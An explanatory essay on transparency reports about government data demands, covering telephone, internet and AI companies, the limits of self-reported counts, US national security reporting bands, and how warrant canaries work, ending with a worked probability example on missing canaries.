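# Law-enforcement transparency reports and what they teach about verifiable AI safety disclosure

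## What a transparency report counts and how the practice began

A transparency report is a periodic publication in which a company or government body counts demands for user data, removals of content, or enforcement actions. Google issued the first one from an internet company in 2010, and telephone carriers, social networks and web hosts followed. Since 2024, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have also issued them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude. The AI companies' counts raise the same question of credibility as the telephone and internet reports, which readers, critics and, occasionally, inspectors have examined for more than a decade.

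### From demand to disclosure

Under OpenAI's (2025) policy for government agencies, in force since January 2026, a detective who wants to know who is behind a ChatGPT account usually starts by submitting a demand through an online portal. The demand must name the officer, identify the account, list the categories of records and give a time period. OpenAI then checks whether the demand is legally valid and strong enough for the data requested, and either discloses the specified data or refuses. Verizon (2014), the telephone carrier, said its staff may also narrow a demand that is too broad or find that the company never had the data.

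The last step is to notify the user. OpenAI does this before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, as in some emergencies or when someone has hijacked the account. The usual obstacle is a gag order, a legal ban on telling the user or the public about the demand. OpenAI notifies the user once the ban expires.

Because of this secrecy, outsiders learn of individual demands slowly and by accident. In October 2025 the journalist Thomas Brewster reported in *Forbes* on a federal search warrant that sought to unmask a ChatGPT user in a child-exploitation investigation, the first known warrant of its kind. Pfefferkorn (2025) pointed out in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that similar warrants might still be under seal, as this one had been until recently. OpenAI had already reported eight requests for content, which require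 a warrant, for the first half of 2024. Its table did not separate federal warrants from state ones, so the count does not contradict the news story. But readers of the table would have known more than a year earlier that law enforcement was requesting users' content.

"Content" is a legal category here. American law separates the content of a communication from everything else about it, and the customary analogy is a letter: content is what is inside the envelope, non-content is the writing on the outside. For a chatbot, content means the text and files that go in and come out. The stronger the claim on a person's privacy, roughly, the harder the demand is to obtain. Woolery, Budish and Bankston (2016), in *The Transparency Reporting Toolkit*, surveyed the reports of 43 US companies and explained the kinds of legal process (formal demands for data) that lie behind the numbers. The main ones,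 along with the emergency request, which compels nothing, are these:

| Kind | Who issues it, and on what showing | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor or investigator, usually without a judge; relevance to an investigation | Name, address, payment details, telephone call records |
| "D order", under section 2703(d) of the Stored Communications Act | A judge; more than relevance, less than probable cause | Other stored non-content records, such as the "to" and "from" lines of emails |
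| Search warrant | A judge; probable cause | Stored content: messages, files, photographs |
| Pen register order | A judge; the agency certifies relevance | Numbers and addresses contacted, in real time |
| Wiretap order | A judge; probable cause, for certain serious crimes only | Content in real time, for 30 days unless a judge renews the order |
| National security letter (NSL) | The FBI, without a judge; relevance to a terrorism or espionage investigation | Name, address, length of service, billing records |
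| Order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | A special court that works in secret; lower standards of proof than in criminal cases | Content and non-content |
| Emergency request | An officer describes a danger of death or serious injury; the company may agree or decline | Whatever the company thinks will avert the harm |

The line between subpoenas and warrants depends partly on company policy. As written, the federal statute lets the government obtain some stored content with less than a warrant. A federal appeals court held in 2010, in *United States v. Warshak*, that the Fourth Amendment protects the contents of email, and most major companies now require a warrant for content. The line is different in other countries. OpenAI's Irish company, which serves users in most of Europe, requires a judge's authorisation before it gives Irish police any user data, except in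 emergencies. That includes data an American prosecutor could get with a subpoena.

### What companies count

For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported 224 requests for non-content data. It disclosed data in response to 146 of them, and those disclosures covered 307 accounts. Most reports give some version of these three counts: requests received, requests that produced data (often as a percentage, 65% here), and accounts affected.

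A request is a single document, but it can ask for a lot of data. In its report on the second half of 2014, AT&T counted 692 demands for "cell tower searches", which ask for every telephone number that registered on a given tower over some period. AT&T ran 1,839 searches to answer them. It did not track how many telephone numbers it handed over, so its records could not show how many people the demands affected.

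Accounts seem to be a better measure of that, but companies count them differently. Google counted an account twice if it appeared first in a subpoena and later in a warrant, and it included accounts that turned out not to exist. It explained that it preferred to overcount. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, counted each account once and gave two totals, one for accounts named in requests and one for accounts whose data it had disclosed. Verizon counted "selectors", meaning identifiers such as telephone numbers, so a customer with two numbers could appear twice.

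The percentage is the hardest of the three to interpret. When police withdraw a vague request and send a better one, GitHub, a site where programmers store code, counts two requests received and one answered, which lowers its rate. CREDO Mobile, a small telephone company, counted requests for which it had no information among those where it "produced" information, which raised its rate. Neither practice is dishonest, and both companies explained what they did. But a ranking of companies by how often they comply with police requests would partly reflect these differences in counting. DigitalOcean, a web host, avoided much of this problem by reporting five outcomes separately: still in process, no data found, rejected, only non-content disclosed, and content disclosed.

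### From the Wiretap Report to the AI companies

Governments began counting surveillance before companies did. A 1968 statute requires the administrative office of the US courts to report wiretaps to Congress, and U.S. Courts' *FAQs* describe how the reporting works. The judge who rules on a wiretap application files a form giving the offence, the type of device and the duration. The prosecutor who applied for the wiretap files another giving the cost, the number of people overheard, and any arrests and convictions. The resulting Wiretap Report leaves out intercepts to which one party consented, nearly all pen registers, and everything under FISA. For 2025 it listed 1,735 wiretaps.

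Google's contribution was to count requests as the company receiving them. In April 2010 Google (2010) published the number of requests it had received from each country between July and December 2009, both for user data and for the removal of content. The Next Web's *Google Launches ‘Government Request Tool’ To Show Censorship Requests* (2010) highlighted the American figures of 3,580 requests for data and 123 for removal. Google could state how often it complied with removal requests, but not yet how often it complied with requests for user data. The difficulty with units was also present from the first week. In *An interview with Google on government access to personal information*, Privacy International asked for the largest number of people whose data Google had disclosed in a single request. Google answered that it could not count its historical data in that way.

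Few companies followed quickly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, began awarding companies gold stars for transparency. In April 2011, its *"Who Has Your Back?" In Depth* gave Google half a star and named it as the only company on the list with a report.

This changed in the summer of 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents on the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency. Internet companies accused of helping the agency now had a reason to publish, and Facebook, Apple and Yahoo issued their first reports, according to the news story *CREDO Mobile Publishes Industry's First Transparency Report* (2014). The telephone companies moved more slowly. Verizon promised a report in 2013, after what EFF called "significant pressure", but CREDO, a phone company with around 125,000 subscribers, published first, in January 2014.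 SC Media's *Credo Mobile first telecom firm to publish transparency report* put CREDO's total for 2013 at 16 requests. Verizon's report came out the same month, and PBS put its total at more than 320,000. Verizon said that only about five percent of those demands sought content of any kind.

Most of these early counts left out national security demands. Google had won permission to publish some information about national security letters (NSLs), but the Justice Department opposed publishing any statistics on FISA requests until Google and others went to the FISA court. A settlement in January 2014 allowed Google to include them, as Salgado (2014) announced for the company in *Shedding some light on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) requests*. Companies must report such demands in bands, such as 0–249, rather than as exact numbers. Some have tried to signal more through warrant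 canaries, which are regularly repeated statements that they have received no secret demand.

By July 2021, 88 technology companies had issued reports, according to *Transparency Reports* (2021), a briefing from the Center for Democracy & Technology. From 2018 onwards, more companies began to include counts of the posts they removed under their own rules rather than at a government's request, and Germany required some of them to publish figures on illegal content twice a year. The European Union's Digital Services Act now imposes a reporting duty of this kind on OpenAI's Irish company.

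The AI companies adopted the format nearly unchanged. OpenAI's table for the first half of 2024 has the same columns as its later ones and lists 37 requests in total. Anthropic's reports go back to the same six months, and its second, for the rest of 2024, lists one request. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 794 requests for the first half of 2026, about 21 times as many as two years earlier. It also gives the number of reports OpenAI made to the CyberTipline, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's US clearinghouse for apparent child sexual abuse material. A table of government requests doesn't include referrals, in which the company itself decides to tell the police about a user, because nobody has made a request.

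### Four questions to ask of a published figure

1. Was every event recorded? This is the question of completeness. In 2025 American judges reported 329 wiretaps for which the courts' administrators received no usable report from a prosecutor.
2. Do two reporters count the same unit? Anthropic treats a request to preserve data, which does not oblige it to disclose any, as a category of its own, while OpenAI's table for the same half-year has no row for such requests.
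3. Does the label mean what readers think? This is validity. OpenAI's 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026 are not 126,597 offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and it counts supplements as well.
4. Could an outsider detect a false number? Reddit disclosed that the Department of Homeland Security had sent it 21 administrative subpoenas in the second half of 2025; had it printed 12, the public would have had no list to check against.

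A count can be accurate without measuring what readers think it measures. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* records that the Drug Enforcement Administration's wiretaps fell from 1,157 in 2024 to 416 in 2025. Anyone who took those figures as a measure of how much the agency listens in would conclude that its surveillance had collapsed. But the agency says it cleared a historic backlog of cases in 2024, which swelled that year's total.

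The fourth question is the hardest. EFF has explained that a Homeland Security subpoena typically comes to light only when the user receives notice and fights it in court, or when the company mentions it in a transparency report. Users who go to court can prove that particular subpoenas exist, but they cannot determine the total number.

### Self-report, comparison and audit

Nearly every figure so far is self-reported. The company keeps the log, decides what goes into it and publishes the total. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that critics doubt such data for this reason and ask how anyone could validate it. Clear definitions help with the second and third questions but not with the first and last, since a company can define a request carefully and still lose a tenth of the requests it receives.

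Comparison means checking the figure against an independent body's record of the same events. This method suits government demands because both the sender and the recipient can record each one. Verizon argued in its first report that the only comprehensive and uniform data was "in the hands of the governments themselves" and called on them to publish it. A company's decision to ban an account has no sender, so only the company and the banned users know about it.

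For the Wiretap Report, the judge and the prosecutor file separately on the same wiretap, which allows a limited comparison of their records. This comparison revealed 329 missing reports, close to a fifth of the year's total. Some prosecutors file late to protect an ongoing investigation, and some file forms that need correction, so the gap does not prove concealment. Comparing two records can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong, and it cannot reveal an event that neither side recorded.

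An audit goes further, because someone other than the reporter examines the underlying records against stated criteria and can check whether an item in the "emergency" column was an emergency. The courts' quality checks on wiretap forms fall well short of this. They test whether a submission is complete, and administrators leave those that fail out of the published report, which makes the count tidier but less complete. The Justice Department's reviews of how the FBI uses NSLs are closer to an audit, because the inspectors can open the case files. To audit a company's count of subpoenas and warrants, an outsider would have to read the demands themselves, including those under seal.

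## What surveys of published reports found missing

Most researchers who study transparency reports have never seen the law-enforcement demands those reports count. They compare many companies' published reports against their own list of what a good report should contain, and note what each company left out. This method is good at finding omissions, but it can't detect false numbers, because a company that invented a complete set of figures would score as well as one that counted carefully.

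### Thirteen telephone companies

*Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022) covers the reports of 13 telephone and internet carriers, from each company's first report up to June 2020. Six were Canadian (Rogers, SaskTel, Shaw, TekSavvy, Telus and Videotron), four were American (AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon), and three represented Britain (BT, Vodafone and Telefonica, which owned O2). All 13 had chosen to publish, so the sample probably makes the industry look more transparent than it is. Bell Canada, one of Canada's leading carriers, refused to issue a report and is not in the sample.

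The survey scored each carrier on five criteria, each with two to four items. A carrier fully met a criterion if it satisfied at least three quarters of the items.

| Criterion | What the authors looked for | Carriers that fully met it |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Types of demand, number of each, share complied with, customers affected | AT&T, Verizon, Telefonica |
| Availability | Regular publication; a page that keeps the old reports | AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile, Verizon, TekSavvy, Telus, Telefonica |
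| Confirmability | A promise to notify customers; a contact or other route for customers with questions | Rogers, TekSavvy |
| Internal signalling | The privacy policy, how staff handle demands, and the company's reasons | TekSavvy, Telus, T-Mobile, BT, Telefonica |
| External signalling | The laws behind the demands, guidance for police, third parties, every market served | Rogers, SaskTel, TekSavvy, Telus, AT&T, Verizon, BT, Vodafone, Telefonica |

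No carrier met all five. TekSavvy, a small Canadian provider, and Telefonica came closest with four each, while Shaw and Videotron fully met none.

The "confirmable" criterion concerns customer notification and privacy contacts, not the accuracy of the figures. Rogers passed because it promised to notify customers where the law allowed and told them how to reach its own privacy officer and the government's. SaskTel failed because it said outright that it would not notify anyone. A carrier that gave no contact details would fail even if its figures were perfect, while invented figures would not prevent a carrier with a helpful privacy office from passing.

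A company could also get full marks for granularity while leaving out some figures. British law forbids carriers to publish figures on interception warrants, the British equivalent of wiretap orders. Ballard and Parsons gave the British carriers some credit for figures on requests from other governments, so Telefonica could be among the three most detailed reporters without publishing how many British warrants it had received.

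The results also differed by country. American carriers published the most numbers but gave customers the fewest ways to ask about their own data. Canadian carriers served their customers better, and British carriers wrote at length about the law (Vodafone's 2016 legal annex ran to 147 pages). The authors attribute these differences to national traditions of thinking about privacy. That may be right, but with three or four companies per country, one unusual legal department could produce the same pattern.

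### What platforms leave out about themselves

In *How transparent are transparency reports?*, Urman and Makhortykh (2023) similarly compared 13 reports from ten technology companies, including Google, Apple, Meta, TikTok and Reddit, with the Santa Clara Principles. Academics and human rights groups wrote these principles to recommend what companies should disclose about content moderation. Urman and Makhortykh started with the latest reports available in November 2021 and checked newer ones until August 2022.

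No report complied fully with the principles, which the drafters meant to be aspirational. Every company except Twitch, the video-streaming site, published the number of government demands by country and how many it had acted on, though Amazon did so only for demands for user data. The companies published much less about their own decisions. Only Snapchat fully reported the posts it had removed and the accounts it had suspended, by country and by rule. No company fully reported how many users had appealed. Apple and Amazon published no figures for content they had taken down on their own initiative.

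Urman and Makhortykh think history may explain part of this, since many companies began reporting after the Snowden leaks. But they also argue that the reports now do more for the companies' image than for readers. Companies are more comfortable publishing the number of government requests for data than disclosing their own mistakes.

Twitch's report, the weakest on government demands, was the only one to mention cases the company itself had referred to the police. The authors could not tell whether the other companies never made such referrals or did not publish them. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes AI companies will publish their referrals.

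*Platform Transparency Reports*, a study by the anti-hate organisation ADL of how large social networks report on hateful content, similarly found that most platforms gave only partial figures. ADL added that outsiders had no independent way to verify them.

### How many companies still report

The longest-running count of reporting companies comes from the digital-rights group Access Now, which began an index of transparency reports in 2014. Its October 2019 article *Going dark* reported that growth had stalled after the rush that followed Edward Snowden's disclosures. Seventy companies had issued at least one report, but only 12 had issued one for every year since their first. That leaves 58 companies with gaps, but the same article puts the share with gaps at 15.71%, or 11 companies, so at least one figure must be wrong. The blogging site Medium and the web host DreamHost had each published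 one report and then stopped.

Access Now's *Transparency Reporting Index* (2025), last updated in November 2024, lists 85 companies. That total is a poor measure of growth because the group has widened its rules to admit companies that publish only content moderation figures. It also keeps companies on the list after they stop reporting, so the total can rise even as the practice declines. The years listed beside each name are more informative, and they show that at least a dozen companies have no data later than 2022, including the pioneer CREDO Mobile. A little over 70 were still active, which suggests that reporting has leveled off rather than collapsed.

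The index leaves out the reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires, so it would not show any shift from voluntary to mandatory reporting. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list.

When X, formerly Twitter, released a new report in September 2024, it took down all the reports published under its previous owners, according to Access Now's *Ten years of tracking transparency* (2025). Readers can no longer compare the new figures with earlier ones on the company's site. The review found progress elsewhere, with new reports from companies in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

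It can be hard to tell whether a company has stopped publishing transparency reports. Ballard and Parsons wrote that Vodafone, the British mobile operator, had issued no disclosure statement since 2015, but the company had changed the report's format and title. Its *Country by Country Disclosure of Law Enforcement Assistance Demands 2016-17* contains a full set of national figures, and Access Now's index shows data for every year from 2013 to 2024.

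### Accurate figures that mislead

Shaw reported its court orders and other demands in ranges of 0–100. As Ballard and Parsons pointed out, readers cannot tell from this whether Shaw received any. A company with 95 demands would report the same range as a company with none.

Telus published exact numbers of requests but not how many customers they affected, and it acknowledged that the number of requests doesn't indicate the number of customers. Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure report* (2014) illustrates how large the difference can be. Suppose one warrant names five people, each of whom uses about eight services, such as a mobile line, two email accounts and some cloud storage, on several devices. If an agency taps all of this, that single warrant could be counted as more than 100 separate intrusions.

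Ballard and Parsons marked carriers down for leaving out the number of customers affected, but Vodafone argued that warrants were the best thing to count. Each warrant records one decision by the state to intrude on somebody's privacy, it said, whereas every company would count accounts and devices differently. That is a good argument if the reader wants to know how often officials use a power, but not if the reader wants to know how many people they used it on. A company could publish both counts, with definitions, and AT&T, Verizon and Telefonica came close to doing so.

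Adding up several companies' reports also causes overcounting. If the police send the same demand to five operators, each operator counts it, so the total is five demands even though there was one investigation and one decision.

Merged categories hide changes in counting methods as well as the number of people affected. Vodafone's heading "communications data" covers records of who called whom, but also names, addresses and lists of the services a customer pays for, and the company's systems did not always distinguish between them. In Italy its count under this heading was more than 600,000 for 2013–14, the largest number in that year's report. For 2016–17 it was 131,067. Vodafone attributed that year's sharp drop to a change in how the Italian government required the data, which led the company to count each consolidated request once, however many individual requests it contained. A reader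 who saw only the two totals would have concluded that the Italian police were requesting much less data.

Delay also makes reports less useful, even when the figures are accurate. BT let four years pass between its reports. Figures that old come too late for a customer choosing a provider or a legislator voting on a surveillance bill.

### Legal limits and company choices

Companies chose to leave some of these gaps, and the law required others. Shaw and Videotron both justified their ranges by citing Canadian government guidelines, but the ranges were a choice. The guidelines were not binding, other Canadian carriers published exact numbers, and neither company followed the rest of the guidelines. The British interception figures are missing because a carrier that published them would break the law.

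Ireland is harder to classify because no statute clearly stopped Vodafone from publishing interception figures there, but when the company asked, the authorities told it not to. A company willing to take more risk might have published anyway. Vodafone said it feared sanctions against its local businesses and, in some countries, against individual employees.

In the United States the law sets the ranges. Congress wrote a revised version of the January 2014 bands into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Under the US Code's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* (2019), a company that has received national security letters or FISA orders with a gag may choose one of four formats:

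| How often | What the company may count | Reporting band | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | NSLs, FISA orders for content and FISA orders for other data, separately, with some detail on the legal authority used | 1,000, starting at 0–999 | FISA figures at least 180 days old |
| Twice a year | The same three categories, without that detail | 500, starting at 0–499 | FISA figures at least 180 days old |
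| Twice a year | All national security demands together | 250, starting at 0–249 | None; covers the previous 180 days |
| Once a year | All national security demands together | 100, starting at 0–99 | One year |

A company can also report the number of customer selectors targeted, in bands of the same width. The law lets it choose how to report, but separating letters from court orders requires wide bands, and using the narrowest band requires merging everything and waiting a year.

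The lowest range in every format starts at zero. A company using the second format that received one FISA order for content, three for other data and no NSLs would have to report 0–499 in each of the three categories. It would report the same ranges if it had received 400 of each. The third format would not show a rise from 10 demands to 240.

The first two formats impose an extra delay for new products. When a company receives the first FISA order covering a particular product or service, it must leave that order out of its reports for 540 days. An upgrade to an existing product does not count as new. But if an AI company received an order for a newly launched chatbot, the order would not appear in these figures for about a year and a half, and the company might have replaced the chatbot by then.

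Twitter tried to publish more precise figures than the bands allowed, and lost in court. As Bress and VanDyke recount in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), the company sent the FBI a two-page draft report in April 2014 and asked which parts it could legally publish. The draft covered the second half of 2013. Twitter wanted to print the exact number of NSLs and FISA orders it had received, including any zeros, or failing that to use much narrower ranges that started at one, such as 1–24. It also wanted to compare itself with Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo. Five months later the FBI replied that the information was classified and allowed Twitter to release the report only with parts blacked out, so Twitter sued.

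In March 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government. The judges agreed that the restriction depended on the content of Twitter's speech, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, and they held that it did. They reasoned that foreign adversaries could use exact figures to learn which services American agencies were watching, then move to ones they were not. The judges relied partly on classified documents that Twitter's outside lawyers were not allowed to read. Judges Bress and VanDyke disagreed in substance only about whether the court needed those documents. VanDyke thought the FBI's public statement was enough.

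EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference" to classification. The government's worry is plausible for a small service, where a suspect would learn something from a count rising from zero to one. It is harder to see how a total for 2013 would have helped an adversary in 2023. Twitter, by then renamed X Corp., asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the court refused on 8 January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*. The bands therefore remain in force, and they apply to AI companies too.

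### Vodafone and the direct link

When a company reports a range, readers at least know that it keeps a count. Vodafone's first report, published in June 2014, described places where no company could keep a count.

The report covered the 29 countries in which Vodafone's businesses had received demands between April 2013 and March 2014. In most of them, an agency that wanted to intercept communications served a demand on the local Vodafone company. A few employees with security clearance checked the paperwork and arranged for the calls or messages to be sent to the agency's monitoring centre. Vodafone kept control of the equipment and had a record of each demand, so it could count them.

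In "a small number of countries", however, the law required Vodafone to give certain agencies a direct link to its network. Those agencies could listen whenever they liked without asking, and Vodafone said it would "not receive any form of demand" there. Where agencies also had permanent access to stored communications data, Vodafone received no demands for that either. Even if its staff kept perfect records, they would have no demands to record for this access.

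The country tables did not solve this problem. Vodafone gave six reasons for leaving a figure out:

- the law prohibited publication;
- Vodafone had not installed interception equipment;
- it was still waiting for guidance from the government;
- it could not safely ask for guidance;
- the authorities had told it not to publish;
- the government already published figures of its own.

The six did not include a direct link, and in some countries the law barred Vodafone's staff from revealing that interception systems existed. A low or missing figure might therefore mean that the police rarely intercepted communications, or that they did so without having to ask Vodafone.

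Some of the published numbers were almost as hard to interpret. Vodafone reported three demands for communications data in France and two in Belgium. It received no interception demands in either country because it had never installed the equipment for interception there. Ermert (2014) noted in *Vodafone and the number game* that a French commission published surveillance statistics, which Vodafone's report did not cite. The French figure reflected Vodafone's business in France and showed very little about surveillance in the country as a whole.

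No one outside Vodafone could check the figures. The accounting firm EY, which reviewed the rest of Vodafone's sustainability report, could not verify them because only cleared employees were allowed to see the demands, and those employees could not discuss them even with their managers. Vodafone relied on its internal auditors instead. It also admitted that it did not reliably record the demands it refused, so it left them out.

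Like Verizon, Vodafone concluded that governments should publish the numbers, but it added that someone independent should verify them first. Only nine of the 29 governments published any at the time. Vodafone's argument is hard to rebut for countries where agencies have direct links, because only the agency could keep a log there. It is also somewhat self-serving, since Vodafone would rather not publish the numbers itself. If an agency could search an AI company's stored conversations without asking the company, the agency would likewise be the only party able to log the searches.

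Progress since then has been slow. According to Vodafone's *Government assistance demands reporting*, which covers its 2021 and 2022 financial years, publishing interception figures was still unlawful in Albania, Egypt, Romania and Turkey, and the Irish government had not changed its position.

### What voluntary reports achieved

Despite these faults, the reports have defenders, whose best argument is that reporting improves a company's internal practices. A company that promises to publish a number has to start recording it. Access Now argues that reporting makes companies review their policies and practices and helps them "get their house in order". Vodafone's experience fits this argument. While preparing its 2014 report, it had its lawyers work out what it could legally publish in each of 29 countries, and it identified its missing record of refusals as a fault to be fixed. In at least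 ten of those countries, no local operator had published such figures before. But this evidence comes from an advocate of reporting and a company that reports, and none of these surveys compared the internal records of companies that publish with those of companies that don't.

Critics also used the reports to press companies for changes. TekSavvy's first report was an open letter answering questions from critics, including Parsons, and the company kept changing its policies in response to what people asked. After sharp criticism, Verizon added a promise to notify users. In South Africa, Vodafone had read the law as forbidding it to publish any figures. Right2Know, a campaign group, then filed requests under the country's access-to-information law, and Vodafone took expert advice and released the statistics. Its later reports routinely include South African figures.

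Company reports can also provide figures that a government doesn't publish. When the Italian justice ministry stopped publishing its interception statistics, Vodafone began publishing its own. Its first figure was 45,034 demands, for 2016–17.

It is more doubtful whether any of this changed what governments do. A few years before his survey with Ballard, Parsons examined telephone companies' reports and found them "only partially effective", according to the abstract reproduced in Citizen Lab's *Chris Parsons on the (in)effectiveness of voluntarily produced transparency reports* (2017). Companies added information to their reports, but governments did not necessarily reveal more about their own activities. Ballard and Parsons left it to later researchers to find out whether better reports lead to more accountable conduct.

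A survey based on a checklist also adopts the companies' idea of what there is to report. Furl's *Transparency reports as CSR reports* summarises a study by Reid, Ringel and Pendleton of 88 companies' reports from 2021. They found that most companies used the reports to advertise their values and present themselves as defenders of their customers, and that American law let companies leave out whatever they liked. Parsons, in *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports*, gives the example of Canadian carriers, which routinely left out the help they gave to government surveillance when no law required it.

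## Warrant canaries and how little a missing one proves

A warrant canary is a regularly repeated statement that a company has received no secret demand. The company is free to say this while it is true, even though it could not admit to receiving a demand. When one arrives, the company stops repeating the statement and leaves readers to draw the conclusion. The name comes from the caged birds that miners carried underground, which sickened from gas before the miners did.

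### How a canary works

*Qubes Canary 048* (2026), from the developers of the security-focused operating system Qubes OS, is a strict warrant canary. This kind takes five steps.

1. The developers write a dated statement. On 9 September 2026 the Qubes team stated that nobody had ever served it with a warrant concerning the project, for instance to hand over its signing keys or to build in a backdoor (a hidden way into the software).
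2. Several of them sign the file digitally. Each uses a secret key that only the signer holds, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key, so an outsider can't forge or alter the statement.
3. They add proof of freshness, usually news headlines that nobody could have known earlier. Whonix (2026), another privacy-focused operating system, quotes news feeds in its November canary to show that the signer did not prepare a stack of them in advance.
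4. They commit to a date for the next one. Qubes promised its next canary for the first fourteen days of December 2026.
5. If a secret order arrives, they let the date pass. First Look Media, a news publisher, planned to do this, according to The Intercept's *First Look Media Publishes Warrant Canary, Releases AutoCanary* (2015). It also gave away software for making canaries.

A canary can also fail less visibly. Qubes OS's *Qubes canaries* says readers should worry if a signer drops out, or if the wording changes significantly without a plausible explanation.

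The signature proves who signed the statement, not that it is true. Whonix concedes that coercion, blackmail or a break-in to the signer's laptop could produce a false canary. Using several signers helps because an attacker would have to coerce or hack all of them.

### A gag may compel silence but probably not a lie

Publishing a canary is legally simplest before any order arrives. EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* explains that a gag order binds a company only once the government has served it. No American law forbids a company to list the demands it has not received.

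The harder question is whether the government could then force the company to keep the statement up. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. A court held, for example, that New Hampshire could not make its citizens carry "Live Free or Die" on their licence plates. Courts have sometimes let the government require businesses to make true statements, such as warnings on cigarette packs, but EFF knew of no court that had upheld compelled false speech.

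*Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (Wexler, 2014) went further, arguing that forcing a company to publish a false canary should trigger strict scrutiny. The government might then struggle to show that making companies lie was necessary, because it already lets them report in bands, which is a less drastic way to keep a secret. It could reply that a switch from zero to a band gives the secret away. Wexler conceded that if courts upheld the gags under the toughest test for censorship, they would probably allow compelled canaries too.

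No American court appears to have settled the matter. None had addressed it when EFF and its partners launched a website to track canaries in 2015, and Twitter's unsuccessful lawsuit didn't settle it either. Just Security, a legal forum, had expected the first case to come from a company under pressure to keep publishing a statement that had become false, but Twitter asked in advance for the right to publish. Still, the ruling against Twitter makes Wexler's argument less reassuring than it was in 2014, because the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and the government won anyway.

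EFF advised any company that received a gagged order to go to court before dropping its canary, and to publish each report at least a few months after the period it covers, so that a judge would have time to rule. The delay is prudent, but it means readers learn that the canary is gone months after the order arrives.

The theory may not apply outside the United States. *Australia Outlaws Warrant Canaries* (Schneier, 2015) describes an Australian law that forbids people to disclose the existence or nonexistence of some warrants. A company that truthfully said it had received no such warrant would break the law.

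### What Canary Watch saw

Canary Watch, a website that tracked warrant canaries, provides the best evidence of how they work in practice. EFF ran it with the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the Calyx Institute, and centres at New York University and Harvard. The site listed 11 canaries at launch, 50 within four months, and almost 70 when the project stopped in 2016.

According to EFF's closing account, almost every canary was unique. Companies published them as plain text, PDFs, images or parts of website banners. Some updated them daily, some yearly, and some never after the first time. Companies also posted updates days or weeks late, moved canaries to new addresses and made small grammatical changes that nobody could interpret. Some canaries vanished and later came back unchanged, while others disappeared along with the whole website.

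The result was "numerous false alarms". EFF did not publish a rate, so the share of missing canaries that had an innocent explanation is unknown. But the monitors, specialists who watched these pages for a year, concluded that readers had to rely on speculation and circumstantial evidence. When they closed the site, they felt obliged to add that no court order had forced them to.

EFF argued that internet users at large could now monitor canaries, citing how fast news of Reddit's missing canary had spread. That works for a site as famous as Reddit, but a small email provider's canary could probably lapse for weeks before anyone noticed.

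### Pinterest, Reddit and SpiderOak

From July 2013, Pinterest printed "National security: 0" in its quarterly reports. In 2015 it moved to half-yearly figures and replaced the zero with 0–249. EFF thought this strongly implied at least one demand, since a company that had received none could have kept printing zero. The new schedule fits that reading, because the law ties this band to six-month periods. This is the most persuasive of the three cases, because Pinterest replaced its statement with the format the law prescribes for recipients. But the band combines all national security demands, so readers can't tell which kind Pinterest received or whether the company handed anything over. Threatpost's *Canary Watch Project Runs Its Course* nevertheless described the figure as a count of national security letters.

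Reddit's canary was a sentence in its transparency report saying that it had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other classified request for user data. The next report, published in spring 2016, omitted the sentence. By 1 April, Schneier (2016) had covered the omission in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, and searches for "warrant canary" rose about tenfold in a month. The omission was suspicious, but it could not show which of the three kinds of demand Reddit had received, if any. The canary could also give only one warning, because once a company can no longer say "never", it cannot use that wording to signal later orders. A statement covering only the past six months could have signaled them.

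In 2018, the online backup company SpiderOak tried to replace its canary with a transparency report. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, at first thought the canary had worked as intended. The company said it had only changed the canary. Schneier replied the next day that changing a canary is equivalent to its death, so either SpiderOak had received a secret demand or it did not understand canaries, and nobody outside the company could know which.

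An employee, Adam Tervort, had already commented under Schneier's post that the canary was still up and had been down only for a few minutes during an update. He also said the company had received no letter, warrant or subpoena. Other commenters refused to believe him. One pointed out that earlier recipients of national security letters had not been allowed to tell their own staff, so Tervort might not have known.

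That is a fair objection to Tervort's evidence, but some commenters went further and argued that SpiderOak's new report, with its row of zeros, was just what a gagged company would publish. This argument undermines canaries altogether, because a canary can be trusted only if the government can't force a company to lie, and in that case readers should have believed the zeros too.

### The arithmetic of a missing canary

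Bayes' rule shows how much a missing canary should change a reader's mind. Suppose that 2% of companies with canaries receive a secret order in a given year, that 90% of those drop the canary, and that 20% of the others let theirs lapse by accident. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured any of them. The probability that a company with a missing canary has received an order is then

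(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 0.018 ÷ 0.214 ≈ 8%.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies receive an order and 18 of them drop their canaries. Of the other 980, 196 let theirs lapse through carelessness. A reader who sees 214 missing canaries cannot tell which 18 were dropped because of an order.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Assumption changed | Dropped because of an order | Lapsed by accident | Chance that a missing canary means an order |
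|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 196 | 8% |
| Every company with an order drops its canary | 20 | 196 | 9% |
| 5% lapse by accident | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 1% lapse by accident | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 20% of companies receive an order | 180 | 160 | 53% |

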